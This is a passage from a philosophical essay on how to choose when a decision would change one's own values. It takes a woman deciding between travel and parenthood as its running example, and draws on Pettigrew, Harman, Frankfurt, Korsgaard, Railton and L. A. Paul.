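Pettigrew accepts that people who discount in this way are usually exploitable, but denies that this makes them irrational. He needs a reply like this because his view leads to reversals even in cases that don't involve chocolate. Once Anne has a child, her present self is a mother, who may well give most of the weight to her own values.

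Shared values are the other main part of connectedness. In *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) explains that giving more weight to selves with similar values is meant to prevent alienation. It also stops people from abandoning their values as soon as others would be easier to satisfy. Without this weighting, a student who despises money might have to study business because they expect to care about money later.

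A later self may lose its weight just because it disagrees strongly. The mother who rates the settled life at 5 is further from present Anne than the one who rates it at 2. In the first calculation, suppose Anne cuts the happier mother's weight from 0.15 to 0.05 for this reason and gives the difference to her present self. Settling down falls from 1.85 to 1.45, travelling rises from 1.6 to 1.7, and travelling wins again. If every self loses weight as its values become more distant, Anne will hardly ever choose anything that would take her far from her current values, which was Pettigrew's own complaint in his OUPblog post. Similarity of values can therefore be only one of several considerations.

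### Which changes make someone seem a different person?

In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found that people thought changes in moral traits alter who someone is more than changes in memory, perception or ordinary preferences do. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), they studied relatives of people with dementia and other neurodegenerative diseases, and found that damage to a patient's moral traits did more than memory loss to make relatives feel that the patient was no longer the same person.

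If Anne's sense of connectedness works like this, coming to prefer a settled life to travelling shouldn't weaken it much. Gandhi's connection to the self who wants to kill would be far weaker, so he could give that self very little weight.

However, these findings describe how people judge identity, not how much weight a future self deserves. These judgements may also depend on whether people approve of the change. In *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015), Kevin Tobia described a man whose character changed after a brain injury. People were more inclined to say that he was no longer the same person if he had become cruel than if he had become kind. Someone who sets weights by their sense of connectedness may therefore give less weight to the selves they disapprove of. Their present values would then affect the result twice, through the present self's ratings and through the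 weights.

### Are the weights too loose?

The obvious complaint is that a person can get almost any answer by choosing suitable weights. In Anne's first calculation, with the past self's weight fixed at 0.1, she should travel if her present self has more than half the weight and settle down if it has less. The requirement that the weights add up to 1 doesn't determine which weights she should use.

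Burri presses this objection with the example of Fernando, who can commit a tenth of his pension to charity. In the published book, Fernando expects that once he retires he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should make the commitment, and connectedness supports this, since Fernando is more closely connected to his present self than to his retired self. But Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits.

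It seems at least as reasonable for Fernanda to give more weight to her later self because its values are morally better. Burri points out that the aggregate utility view can easily allow this. She considers this a problem because the view can accommodate whichever answer we find reasonable, so it doesn't lead us to the answer. She still recommends the book to people facing such choices because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

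The view does rule some things out. For the woman who cares about woodland when young and concerts when old, any weighted average of her two selves' utilities ranks 3 acres and 3 concerts above the 2 acres and 2 concerts she gets on the present-preference view. Standard decision theory also leaves a lot open, because it allows almost any preferences.

But that comparison only partly answers Burri. Standard theory is about what a person should do given what they want. Anne already knew what each of her selves wanted and was asking how much each should count. Moral superiority doesn't settle this without a further judgement either. If Fernanda already thinks that giving to charity is better than buying portraits, her present values include a reason to favour her later self. If she doesn't, she has no reason of her own to give that self extra weight, and someone else would have to tell her that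 she should.

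## Does later approval or satisfaction justify the change?

Anne might prefer a simpler test than a set of weights. She could ask whether she would be glad, once she had a child, that she had done it. People make all sorts of choices this way. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she could either work on a paper or go to a film. Realising that she would be glad the next day if she worked helped her see that she should.

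The same reasoning can lead people to make bad choices. Harman imagines a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. Having one now would damage her education, and she would be a better mother when she was older. She should wait, even though she knows that if she had the baby now, she would love the child and be glad she hadn't waited.

Later gladness is easy to dismiss when it comes from a drug that makes someone pleased with terrible choices, or from misleading evidence that persuades an explorer that a pointless expedition was worthwhile. The girl wouldn't be confused in either of these ways. As a mother, she could admit that things would have gone better if she had waited and had a different child, but she would still prefer having the child she has. Harman thinks this preference is entirely reasonable, because it comes from loving him.

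### Why the girl's reasoning fails

Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, someone should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it and that she won't then be in a worse position to know the facts or judge what matters.

A similar principle for beliefs has some appeal. If you know that tomorrow, on evidence at least as good as today's, you will reasonably be 90% sure of something, perhaps you should be 90% sure already. Beliefs always aim at the truth, so you can treat your later self as an expert. Harman argues that preferences have no such constant aim. What someone can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom they love, and the girl doesn't yet love a child who doesn't exist.

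The girl's future gladness can't show that she must have a baby now, because if she waited and had a son in her twenties, she would be glad of that too. Harman also denies that being glad either way would make both choices reasonable. Waiting would be so much better for the girl that having the baby now would be unreasonable, however certain she is to be glad of it.

On Harman's account, later gladness is evidence that a choice was right, but it doesn't make the choice right. In one example, someone chooses between finishing a paper and seeing a film. Finishing the paper is better, which explains both why she should work and why she would be glad she did. Later gladness isn't good evidence if it would be unreasonable, rest on misleading information, or come from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. In Harman's example of the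 last problem, someone who likes challenging authority considers joining the army reserves, where she might come to value obedience and toughness and be glad of the change for that reason.

Anne's gladness as a mother would come largely from love for her child, so it tells her little about whether to have one, though it doesn't count against having one. Advice from parents has the same problem. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses to the value of parenthood because they reflect on how glad they are that their own children exist.

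### Comparing the right ratings

Pettigrew discusses a similar choice. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer around age forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child without that risk. Whichever child she has, she will come to prefer that child's existence to the other's.

Pettigrew finds two faults in the argument that a woman may conceive now because she will later be glad she did. It ignores her present preference for waiting, and it compares the wrong ratings. Her gladness as a mother would depend on how highly she then rates the life she has compared with the alternative. Pettigrew instead compares how highly she would rate each life while living it, as in the marriage case. He assumes that these two ratings are equal, so her present preference decides the matter and she should wait.

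Another of Harman's examples shows why the second fault matters. A mother of four is just managing to combine her career with a happy family life, and a fifth child would leave all of them considerably worse off. If she had the fifth child, though, the thought of that child not existing would be unbearable. Suppose her later ratings would be as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Life with four children | Life with five children |
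|---|---|---|
| **If she stops at four** | 6 | 2 |
| **If she has a fifth** | −20 | 5 |

She would be much gladder about having the fifth child than about stopping at four, by 25 points to 4. But she would rate her life at 5 with five children and at 6 with four. She should stop at four by Pettigrew's comparison, especially if she prefers that now.

The result depends on how far loving the fifth child would raise her rating of her own life. Suppose it would raise that rating from 5 to 10, while her present ratings are 6 for having four children and 2 for having five. If her present self has weight α, having the fifth child is worth 2α + 10(1 − α), which is more than 6 whenever α is below a half. Harman thinks the mother should stop at four because of what would happen to her family. Pettigrew's method excludes her gladness from the calculation, but strong enough later satisfaction can still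 outweigh her present judgement.

Pettigrew concludes that "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning is always mistaken, even when someone is choosing between a run and a film. This seems too harsh if the reasoning is only meant as a rough guide. Suppose that the next day a person would rate the run at 5 and the film at 3, whichever they chose. If they ran, they would be glad they did, and they would also rate their evening higher than if they had watched the film. These two comparisons can disagree only when the choice itself changes the ratings. So the reasoning is fairly safe for planning a free evening, but unsafe for choices that change a person's values.

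### Nudges that create their own approval

Governments sometimes rely on later approval too. A nudge changes how people's options are presented without removing any of them. A cafeteria manager might list the apple above the chocolate bar because customers want, on reflection, to eat healthily. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, think such nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2024) asks whether this should mean their judgement before or after the nudge.

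In the cafeteria example, it hardly matters whether the nudge produced the customers' later approval, because they wanted to eat well all along. It matters more when people had no view beforehand. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein on people whose preferences come from a default option or from the way someone describes a choice. These people are happy afterwards, and perhaps grateful, but the nudge caused them to feel that way.

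Parenthood is a more extreme case. In Open for Debate's *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew imagines that he would rather stay child-free and that the government nudges him into adopting a child. He comes to love the child and approves of the nudge. He might approve even if the government had used subliminal messages or months of emotional blackmail. Thaler and Sunstein's test requires the person to judge with plenty of time, full information and no errors in reasoning, but a devoted parent could meet these conditions and still be grateful.

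Nudges are supposed to help people pursue the ends they already have, and this one would give him a new end. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the test can fail to give a single answer when a choice transforms someone, because people might be happy whichever option they chose. They suggest that asking directly about welfare may settle some of these cases, although such different lives may be hard to compare.

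Pettigrew thinks the test still fails if it requires approval both before and after the change, although this would rule out pushing a contentedly child-free person into adoption. Suppose someone now rates parenthood at 10 and a child-free life at 9, and would keep those ratings without children. As a parent, they would rate parenthood at 2 and a child-free life at 1. They would approve of a nudge towards parenthood both before and after it, but they would end up with a life they rate at 2 instead of one they would have rated at 9.

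Pettigrew's post does not settle on a test, but his weighted average suggests one that allows a nudge only towards the option with the higher total. If the present self in this example has a weight of α, parenthood scores 10α + 2(1 − α) and the child-free life scores 9. A nudge towards parenthood would fail the test unless the present self had more than seven-eighths of the weight.

This improves on asking for approval twice, but it wouldn't reliably protect the person the government pressures into adopting. Suppose he now rates parenthood at 3 and a child-free life at 7, and would rate parenthood at 9 as a parent. The nudge passes if his present self has less than a third of the weight. Someone would have to set that weight for him, and it would be alarming if the government did. The weighted total is also the same whether officials send him a leaflet or blackmail him, so the test needs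 a separate rule about how they may influence him.

### The drug and the grapes

Perhaps a change can be good for someone because it leaves more of their desires satisfied, whether or not they approve of it. Parfit tested this idea with a thought experiment about an addictive drug. Someone injects you with the drug, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. You have ample supplies, so you can satisfy the desire at once.

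If a life goes better the more satisfied desires it contains, and the stronger they are, the drug is a great benefit, because it gives you one very strong satisfied desire a day. Yet most people would see no benefit in it. Parfit thought this counted against simply adding up satisfied desires, and in favour of giving more authority to people's preferences about their lives as a whole, such as the preference most of us have not to be addicts, even with a free supply.

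The drug creates a want together with its object. Getting rid of a want can also improve the match. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the fox in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to discuss adaptive preferences, which people form or change to fit the available options. If unsatisfied wants were the only problem, the fox would be no worse off than one who had eaten the grapes and wanted no more.

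Still, it would be a mistake to reject every change that works this way. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, describes a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents can't fulfil her wish, so it is kind of them to interest her in painting or sport. Zinke also mentions a couple who can afford only one honeymoon and want to take it together, but one prefers the sea and the other the mountains. They can't both get what they want unless at least one changes their mind.

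The teenager might object that she doesn't want anyone to interfere with her ambition. This is a higher-order preference, and Zinke points out that her parents could avoid frustrating it by changing it first. If so, satisfaction alone does very little to protect people from having their preferences changed. Zinke imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and creates maximally strong ones for whatever is already true. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, everyone connected to the machine passionately wants it to be even. Few people would want to be connected, even though the machine would satisfy their preferences about as fully as possible.

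Zinke suggests a rule that would let the parents act but rule out using the machine: satisfy people's actual preferences where possible, and change them only where they can't be satisfied. The rule is sensible, but a theory that counts only the amount of satisfaction can't explain it. Its appeal seems to come from autonomy, or from the thought that people should shape their own wants. Elster's distinction between deliberate and unnoticed adaptation comes from the same concern.

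### Changing the want or changing the world

The puzzle also arises when nobody else is interfering. *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (Dorsey, 2018) describes Faith, who can either become an astronaut, which she wants, or take a pill that is certain to make her want what she already has. If satisfying preferences is what makes a life go well, the two options seem equally good, yet the pill looks like a poor substitute for going into space.

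Faith can't avoid the puzzle by saying that preferences are hard to change, because the pill makes changing them easy. Counting only the preferences she would have if she were fully informed and rational doesn't help either, since the pill could change those too.

Dorsey's answer depends on what is valuable when a preference is satisfied. On a satisfaction theory, it is the match between the preference and the world. On an object theory, it is the thing preferred, which is good for the person because they prefer it. Suppose Faith now rates an astronaut's life at 10 and her current life at 4, and the pill would raise her rating of her current life to 10. On a satisfaction theory, she gets a match worth 10 whether she becomes an astronaut or takes the pill and keeps her current life. On an object theory, she has reason to become an astronaut, since that is the life she now prefers and the pill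 would not give it to her.

On Dorsey's view, then, prudence gives her no reason to take the pill, but taking it isn't imprudent in itself. She is imprudent in not becoming an astronaut. The same approach explains why Parfit's drug has no appeal beforehand. You don't want the injections yet, so a plentiful supply of them isn't a good you are missing. Once you are addicted, you want the next injection and may well have a reason to take it.

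A satisfaction theorist can reply that after the pill, Faith will prefer her current life, so it will then be just as good for her. Dorsey also counts future preferences, but he means the preferences someone is going to have, and until Faith alters hers, they still favour becoming an astronaut. This seems right when a person's preferences are on a clear course that the pill would interrupt. Anne's may have no such course, and Dorsey allows that if no fact settles a person's future preferences, there may be no definite answer about what is prudent for them.

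David Sobel challenged Dorsey with the case of a preference that is only a whim and that nobody could satisfy. Why not take a pill that would replace it with one the person could satisfy? One of Dorsey's replies is that satisfaction as such might provide a weak reason, strong enough to justify dropping a whim but not to compete with something a person deeply wants. This would also fit the fox's case. He should look for a ladder if he could find one, but if he truly can't reach the grapes, he loses nothing by ceasing to want them and spares himself some frustration.

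### Which preferences should measure welfare?

Object theories must still specify whose preferences pick out the good things, and so must anyone comparing how well off people are. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve asks what public measure of welfare a society should use. The measure should reflect what each person wants for themselves and avoid favouring one reasonable view of the good life over another. Richard Arneson proposed measuring how far people satisfy the preferences they would have for themselves after ideal deliberation.

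Voorhoeve thinks this measure has to include preferences about which preferences to have. Paul, for example, has an artist's values and would rather be a struggling artist who loves art than a rich banker who loves banking. If we asked only which job he prefers while his tastes stay fixed, we would miss his wish to remain someone who cares about art.

Suppose Paul rates his prospects on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. He now rates the struggling artist's life at 0.8 and the banker's life, including the banker's values, at 0.3. If he goes to business school and becomes a banker, he will rate that life at 1. Business school would therefore make him much worse off by his present preferences but give him the best available life by his later ones.

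Neither standard is satisfactory. Judging by the later preferences ignores how much Paul now cares about what sort of person he becomes, while judging by the earlier ones means officials will go on counting a contented banker as badly off because of values he no longer holds. We also can't settle the question by saying that 1 is more than 0.8, because Pettigrew's complaint about 0-to-1 scales applies here too.

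Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods and conditions that people with many different outlooks recognise as valuable. Health might be on it. Such a list wouldn't change whenever Paul's preferences did. But it would be less sensitive to what he in particular cares about, and that sensitivity was the main attraction of using preferences.

Policies that affect a whole society make the problem worse. Suppose a government taxes meat heavily for thirty years and people come to like eating less of it. The loss to them is large by their original tastes but small by their later ones. When a small nudge leads a customer to choose an apple over chocolate, we might ask which preference fits better with the rest of what they want. If their wish for chocolate conflicts with their plans and they regularly regret it, the preference for the apple is probably the better guide to their welfare.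 But thirty years of different food, habits and neighbours could change people's plans and regrets as well. A more promising approach is to treat preferences as evidence of what is good for people and combine them with other evidence, such as how healthy people are. This may only narrow the range of answers, but we don't have to treat one set of tastes as the true one.

### When adapting is reasonable

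Critics of adaptive preferences sometimes compare disabled people to the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. On this view, deaf people who are glad to be deaf have only adapted to a bad situation, so we shouldn't take their preference at face value. Elizabeth Barnes has criticised this view, and Harman also rejects the idea that the preference is misguided. Deafness may have shaped someone's character, friendships and interests, and they can reasonably value the life they have and the person they have become.

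But Harman denies that this shows what parents should choose for a deaf baby who could gain some hearing from a cochlear implant. The baby's character hasn't yet formed around being deaf, so the adult's reason doesn't apply. This point doesn't depend on whether deafness makes a life worse. Harman thinks it does, because it closes off possibilities, but she acknowledges that this is controversial. The failure of one argument against implants doesn't prove that deafness makes a life worse, and Pettigrew disagrees with her account of the disability literature.

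Someone who loses their hearing at forty is in a different position from the baby. Suppose they loved concerts but, after some miserable years, came to care more about gardening and sign-language theatre. If nothing could have restored their hearing, the change looks reasonable, much like the teenager's turn from singing to painting. They have found things worth caring about and needn't pretend, as the fox ridiculously does, that what they can't have was never worth wanting.

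Later satisfaction has to be treated differently when other people have closed off the options. A woman whose family kept her out of school may, at forty, be content with domestic life and have no wish to study. Rosa Terlazzo argues that the same adaptation can be good for a person when judged from one point in her life and bad when judged from another. The woman's present life may suit her better than a university course would, yet at ten she might have been much better off with an education that gave her different wants. So it could be wrong to push her into a classroom now, and just as wrong to use her contentment as a reason for keeping her daughter out of school.

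## Whose endorsement counts on reflection?

The woman whose family kept her out of school is content, but she might be angry if she thought about how she came to want so little. Being satisfied with a value is different from approving of it. Reflective endorsement is approval of a value after considering it, its origins and its alternatives. It might settle questions about preference change that later satisfaction could not.

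Harry Frankfurt made a version of this idea famous in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which compares two drug addicts. Both want the drug and also want to stay off it. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to stay off it, so when he takes the drug, he feels overpowered by the craving. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire he acts on.

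Frankfurt calls it a second-order volition when someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of wanting to want to concentrate on one's work. Frankfurt thought nobody could be a person without such volitions. He also thought, according to notes from Pomona College, that having free will means being free to will what one wants to will. The unwilling addict lacks this freedom. To find out which desire he endorses, we should ask which one he wants to act on, not which is stronger.

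### Which preferences would Anne prefer to have?

Anne could ask a similar question, though she isn't an addict. According to an essay from Oxford University Press (2021), Edna Ullmann-Margalit used the term "rationality base" for everything a person draws on to make decisions, such as beliefs and desires. A big decision alters this base in a crucial and irreversible way. In *Opting*, she contrasted such decisions with religious or political conversion and with drifting into a new life.

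Pettigrew credits her with a solution, which is to let higher-order preferences settle choices that would change first-order preferences. Anne should ask whether she would rather be someone who puts travel first or someone who puts a child first. If she would rather be the second, she should have the child, even though she now prefers to travel.

Ullmann-Margalit is more hesitant. In a footnote to *Big Decisions* (2006), she describes a man who put off having children because his friends had all become boring after becoming parents. He eventually had a child and became just as boring, but he was happy. He had preferred not to have the preferences of a boring parent, but once he had them, he seems to have approved of having them. She thinks we need second-order preferences to make sense of the story, but she leaves open whether he chose rightly and on whose behalf we should answer.

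Anne might not even know which preferences she would rather have. The same article quotes a poem by Piet Hein that recommends tossing a coin to notice what you are hoping for while it is in the air. This could tell Anne what she wants now. But if she found she was hoping for the child, she would still have to work out whether she wanted a child or only wanted to be the sort of person who wants one.

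### Two objections to going up a level

The first difficulty, which the reluctant father's story illustrates and Pettigrew also raises, is that second-order preferences often change along with first-order ones. Someone without children may want to keep their child-free preferences, but as a parent they would want to have a parent's preferences. They would then have to choose between two sets of second-order preferences, and third-order preferences might not settle the choice because they might change too.

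The same problem affects theories of autonomy that require people to endorse their own preferences. Pettigrew asks when they must do so. If they only have to endorse a preference while they have it, an addict who has come to approve of his addiction counts as autonomous. If they have to endorse it beforehand, many devoted parents don't count as autonomous, because they didn't endorse their devotion before they felt it.

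This is a problem only when both levels change together, and sometimes they don't. The unwilling addict's wish to be free of his craving may last for years while the craving comes and goes. Giang will probably still approve of frivolity once he has more of it. If Anne had wanted since she was twenty-five to be someone who puts family first, and would go on wanting this whether or not she had a child, Ullmann-Margalit's question would have a stable answer. But a stable answer is least likely in cases like the reluctant father's, where people most need help.

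The second objection is that even a stable higher-order preference needs some claim to authority. When it conflicts with a first-order preference, a person could resolve the conflict by changing either one. Pettigrew cites Marilyn Friedman, who pressed this point against theories like Frankfurt's. Suppose a woman's family taught her that ambition is unbecoming. She wants a promotion and wishes she didn't. Her second-order preference may just be a product of that teaching, while her desire for the promotion may have survived it.

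The strength of the higher-order preference also matters. Anne rates travelling at 2 and settling down at 1. Suppose these ratings leave out her wish to be someone who puts family first. If fulfilling that wish is worth 0.5, settling down rises to 1.5 and she should still travel. If it is worth 1.5, settling down rises to 2.5 and she should have the child. This seems sensible, but it only applies the present-preference view to everything she now wants, as we did for Giang. If higher-order preferences always took priority, even a wish worth 0.01 would override her desire to travel, and it is hard to see why it should.

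### Korsgaard's defence

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argues that because people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, the desire's strength can't answer the question. They need a reason, and she thinks reasons come from a person's practical identity, a description under which they value themselves and find their life worth living, such as friend, parent or citizen. On this account, a person's reflective verdict has an authority that another competing desire would lack, because the verdict is how they make up their mind.

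*Choosing to be changed* applies a similar idea to life-changing choices. Julia, a doctor in England, is deciding whether to work in a Syrian war zone. She can't know what it will be like or how it will change her, but she knows she values being a doctor and helping people in need. This gives her a good reason to go, much as valuing friendship gives someone a reason to sit with a grieving friend instead of watching football. According to the article, a decision made this way is justified no matter how the experience changes the person.

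That seems right about the decision, but it doesn't follow that the change is justified. Suppose Julia comes home exhausted and no longer cares about her patients. She can still say that going was reasonable, given what she valued then. But her old identity doesn't show that she should approve of her new indifference, and she may no longer accept that identity as a standard.

The theory is also less helpful when a person's identities conflict. Anne is a traveller, John's partner and someone who has long dreamed of a family, and these don't all favour the same choice. The article also notes that social identities come with norms, which give people reasons only if they identify with them. Yet Friedman's objection applies here as well, because Anne might identify with the role of mother because her relatives have spent years telling her that a woman her age should want it.

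Korsgaard also argues that beneath these changeable identities, everyone has an identity as a human being who needs reasons to act, and that valuing it commits us to valuing humanity in other people. If she is right, this would count against Gandhi's desire to kill after taking the pill, however strongly he endorsed that desire. But it wouldn't settle Anne's choice, because people can value humanity whether they travel or raise a child.

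### Four patterns of endorsement

Higher-order preferences and practical identities can both change, so we have to consider who endorses a change and when. The table shows four possibilities, using invented ratings. We assume each person rates an unchanged life at 5 and would go on doing so. The ratings of the changed life include any approval or disapproval of the new values.

| Who endorses the change | Example | Rating of changed life before | Rating after |
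|---|---|---|---|
| Both selves | Giang comes to value frivolity | 6 | 8 |
| Only the earlier self | A lawyer trains herself to be ruthless, then wishes she weren't | 7 | 2 |
| Only the later self | The reluctant father becomes a boring parent | 3 | 9 |
| Neither self | A patient's medicine gives him a craving to gamble | 3 | 3 |

On the present-preference view, Giang and the lawyer should go ahead, but the father and the patient shouldn't. We get the same answers if we ask which preferences they would now prefer to have. If we instead follow Bykvist and compare how they would rate each life while living it, Giang and the father should go ahead, but the lawyer and the patient shouldn't.

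On Pettigrew's aggregate utility view, the present and future selves agree about Giang and the patient, so only the other two cases depend on the weights. If the present self has weight α, the lawyer's changed life is worth 7α + 2(1 − α), which is more than 5 when α is above 0.6. The father's is worth 3α + 9(1 − α), which is more than 5 when α is below two-thirds. With equal weights, the father should have the child and the lawyer shouldn't become ruthless. We can't work out what the weights should be just from knowing who endorses the change.

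We could require both selves to endorse a change, which would allow only Giang's. This rule is cautious, but it would have kept the father from a life he loved. We could instead let the later self decide, but that would also permit Gandhi's pill, since Gandhi, like the father, disapproves beforehand and approves afterwards. The difference is that Gandhi would come to want to kill people, whereas the father's new desire to talk about nappies is harmless.

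A person can also endorse a choice without endorsing the change in values it causes. Some Parkinson's medicines can cause compulsive gambling. If a patient's medicine also stops a severe tremor, he might rate life on it at 6 both before and after starting it, even though he hates the craving to gamble. Under all three theories, he should then take it.

Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, shows the reverse. She is thinking of writing a novel that would meet her present literary standards. But writing it would raise those standards, and she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had written it. She might welcome the improvement in her taste both before and after writing the novel, and still regret having written it.

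### An adviser who knows everything

If neither the earlier nor the later self has a clear right to decide, perhaps a better-informed self does. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A Lonnie who fully understood his condition and reasoned without error would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. Railton thinks a person's good is what such an idealised self would want the actual person to want.

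This wording matters because the idealised self may want different things for itself than for the actual self. An Anne who knew everything would not need a guidebook, but she might well want the actual Anne to buy one.

David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) links the approach to higher-order preferences. He thinks that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which include imagining it as fully and vividly as possible. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) bases reasons on what people would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, which includes making their desires into a coherent and justifiable whole.

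The proposal is attractive for Anne because it doesn't automatically favour either self. An idealised Anne would know what thirty years with a child and thirty years of travelling would each be like. She could then tell the actual Anne which life to choose.

### Could one mind appreciate both lives?

This assumes that one person could take in everything relevant to both lives, an assumption David Sobel challenged in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). What some lives are like to live depends partly on not knowing about others. For example, an adviser who has tried every other kind of life can't experience Amish life the way someone who grew up in it and knows little of the outside world does.

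One response is to let the adviser live each life in turn, with amnesia in between, and restore all the memories at the end. But the adviser would then have to compare remembered lives that each seemed good or bad from a different point of view. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), argues that a person's character affects how they appreciate facts about a life. An anxious person and an adventurous person could know the same facts about a sea voyage and feel very differently when they consider it. An adviser with only one character may be unable to appreciate some of the lives properly, but if it takes on a different character for each life, it is unclear which character should compare them.

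Anne's case makes this especially hard. To know what being a mother is like, her adviser would have to love the child. If she still loves the child when she compares the lives, she will be about as partial as any other devoted mother. If the love has faded, she may remember that it mattered without being able to feel why. Lewis could reply that we need only the fullest possible acquaintance, not perfect acquaintance. But we would still have to decide whether the adviser should still love the child when she compares the lives.

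Information is still useful despite this objection. Lonnie's adviser can know what dehydration does without having lived as a milk drinker. The objection is strongest for choices between whole lives, where the theory seemed likely to be most useful.

### Different routes to different answers

Even if one mind could hold all the facts, the order in which it considered them might matter. Suppose Anne first thinks about how her relatives' hints have influenced her and becomes suspicious of any wish she has for a child. When it later occurs to her that she travels partly to avoid commitment, she dismisses the idea because it sounds like something her aunt would say. If she had started with her fear of commitment, she might have dismissed the worry about her relatives as another excuse to avoid commitment.

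Depending on which route she took, Anne could end up wanting to travel or wanting a child. Both versions of her would know the same facts and have consistent values, and each could explain where the other went wrong.

Perhaps the different versions of Anne would agree if they thought for long enough. Smith expects fully rational people to converge on what they would want done in the same circumstances. That may be true, but it needs an argument. If the facts alone don't determine what Anne should want for its own sake, it isn't obvious why knowing all of them would lead every version of her to want the same thing.

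Partial agreement can still rule out some choices, since hardly any careful route of reflection would lead Anne to spend her life collecting marbles. But it may not rule out either travelling or having a child, and further rules for picking an answer raise the earlier difficulties again. If we let all the idealised Annes vote and 60 out of 100 wanted a child, that result would depend on which routes we included and whether we counted two similar routes as one or two. These decisions are as open as the choice of Pettigrew's weights. Following the idealised Anne closest to the actual one would favour her current values and bring back the charge of confinement.

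Anne could also choose the method of reflection herself, such as conversations with friends, a month alone or a long list of arguments. But if she chooses by her present preferences, those preferences determine the method that was supposed to test them. If we ask which method she would choose after ideal reflection, we must already know what ideal reflection is. Her approval of a method after using it isn't enough, because she might also approve of brainwashing after undergoing it.

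### Why listen to the idealised self?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks the more basic question of why an idealised self's wants should count for more than the actual person's. We trust someone with good eyesight and an accurate watch to tell us the time because they are more likely to get it right. But if an option is good for Anne *because* her idealised self would want it for her, there is no prior fact about what is good for her that this self could get right. So we need another reason to prefer its wants to hers.

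A defender can say that people want things as they really are, and that information corrects their mistakes about those things. This works well for Lonnie, who wants to feel better and whose adviser only tells him that milk won't help. For Anne, the information might do more than correct a mistake. Vividly imagining a child could make her want one for its own sake, much as the news of a death made someone stop caring for company. The actual Anne can accept everything her adviser says about the two lives and still ask why she should adopt the adviser's new desire.

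So reflective endorsement has different kinds of authority in different cases. When Anne approves today of becoming someone who wants a child, her approval is one of her present values, and she should weigh it according to its strength. It is also a kind of permission that her relatives can't give for her. But it doesn't show that the change would be good, as the lawyer who wanted to be ruthless found out.

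The approval of Anne's better-informed selves is more like evidence. If almost every careful way of thinking about the choice would lead her to want the child, she has good reason to suspect that she is overlooking something, and she should try to find out what. If half of them would lead her to keep travelling, more reflection may still help her understand both lives better, but she might not learn which to choose. She would then have to decide which of those people she wants to become.

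## Informed choice when the outcome cannot be imagined

An idealised Anne would know what both lives are like. The actual Anne has never had a child, and the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that she can't know what having one would be like until she does. If Paul is right, Anne doesn't know what she would be valuing, which is a problem even before she asks whose values should count.

Paul calls an experience transformative when it changes a person both epistemically and personally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines the epistemic change as learning what the experience is like, which the person couldn't have learned without having it. It defines the personal change as a change in central features of the person, such as their core preferences and life goals.

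Either change can happen alone. Someone who tries Vegemite for the first time learns what it tastes like and otherwise stays the same. A person whose politics drift from left to right over thirty years ends up with different values, perhaps without having an unfamiliar kind of experience. Parenthood usually brings both changes, and so would becoming a vampire, which Paul imagines you have a single chance to do. In his example, your friends have already become vampires and are happy with their new lives. Even a vegetarian Buddhist neighbour, who was bitten against her will, now loves being one.

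### Paul's argument

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, starts from Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the science of colour, but she learns something when she first sees red. Until then she can't tell whether she will find it joyful or frightening, or how intensely. Paul thinks that people without children are in Mary's position. Applied to Anne, her argument runs as follows:

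1. Anne can't know what having her own child would be like until she has one.
2. If she can't know what an outcome would be like, she can't rationally put a value on living through it.
3. That value, which Paul calls subjective value, is central to Anne's choice.
4. If she can't put a value on something so central, she can't rank the two lives.
5. So she can't rationally choose between them on this basis.

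The conclusion applies equally to staying childless, since Anne would have to compare that life with parenthood, which she can't assign a value to. But it applies only to people who choose by imagining how each life would feel. Paul doesn't object to a queen having a child because she needs an heir.

Paul thinks this is worse than ordinary risk. A gambler may not know whether they will win, but they know what the prize is. Some decision rules don't require probabilities, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but even these require some idea of how bad each outcome would be. A nervous diner can play safe by ordering steak instead of an unusual seafood dish, because they have eaten good and bad versions of both. Someone who has never tasted anything like Vegemite can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as possible outcomes, but Paul says they won't know how delicious or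 disgusting it could be.

Suppose someone is deeply sad that they can't have a child, because they expected the experience to be wonderful. Paul also accepts that, on her view, this sadness isn't rational, though it isn't blameworthy either. This is hard to believe, which gives us a reason to re-examine the second premise.

### What other people can tell her

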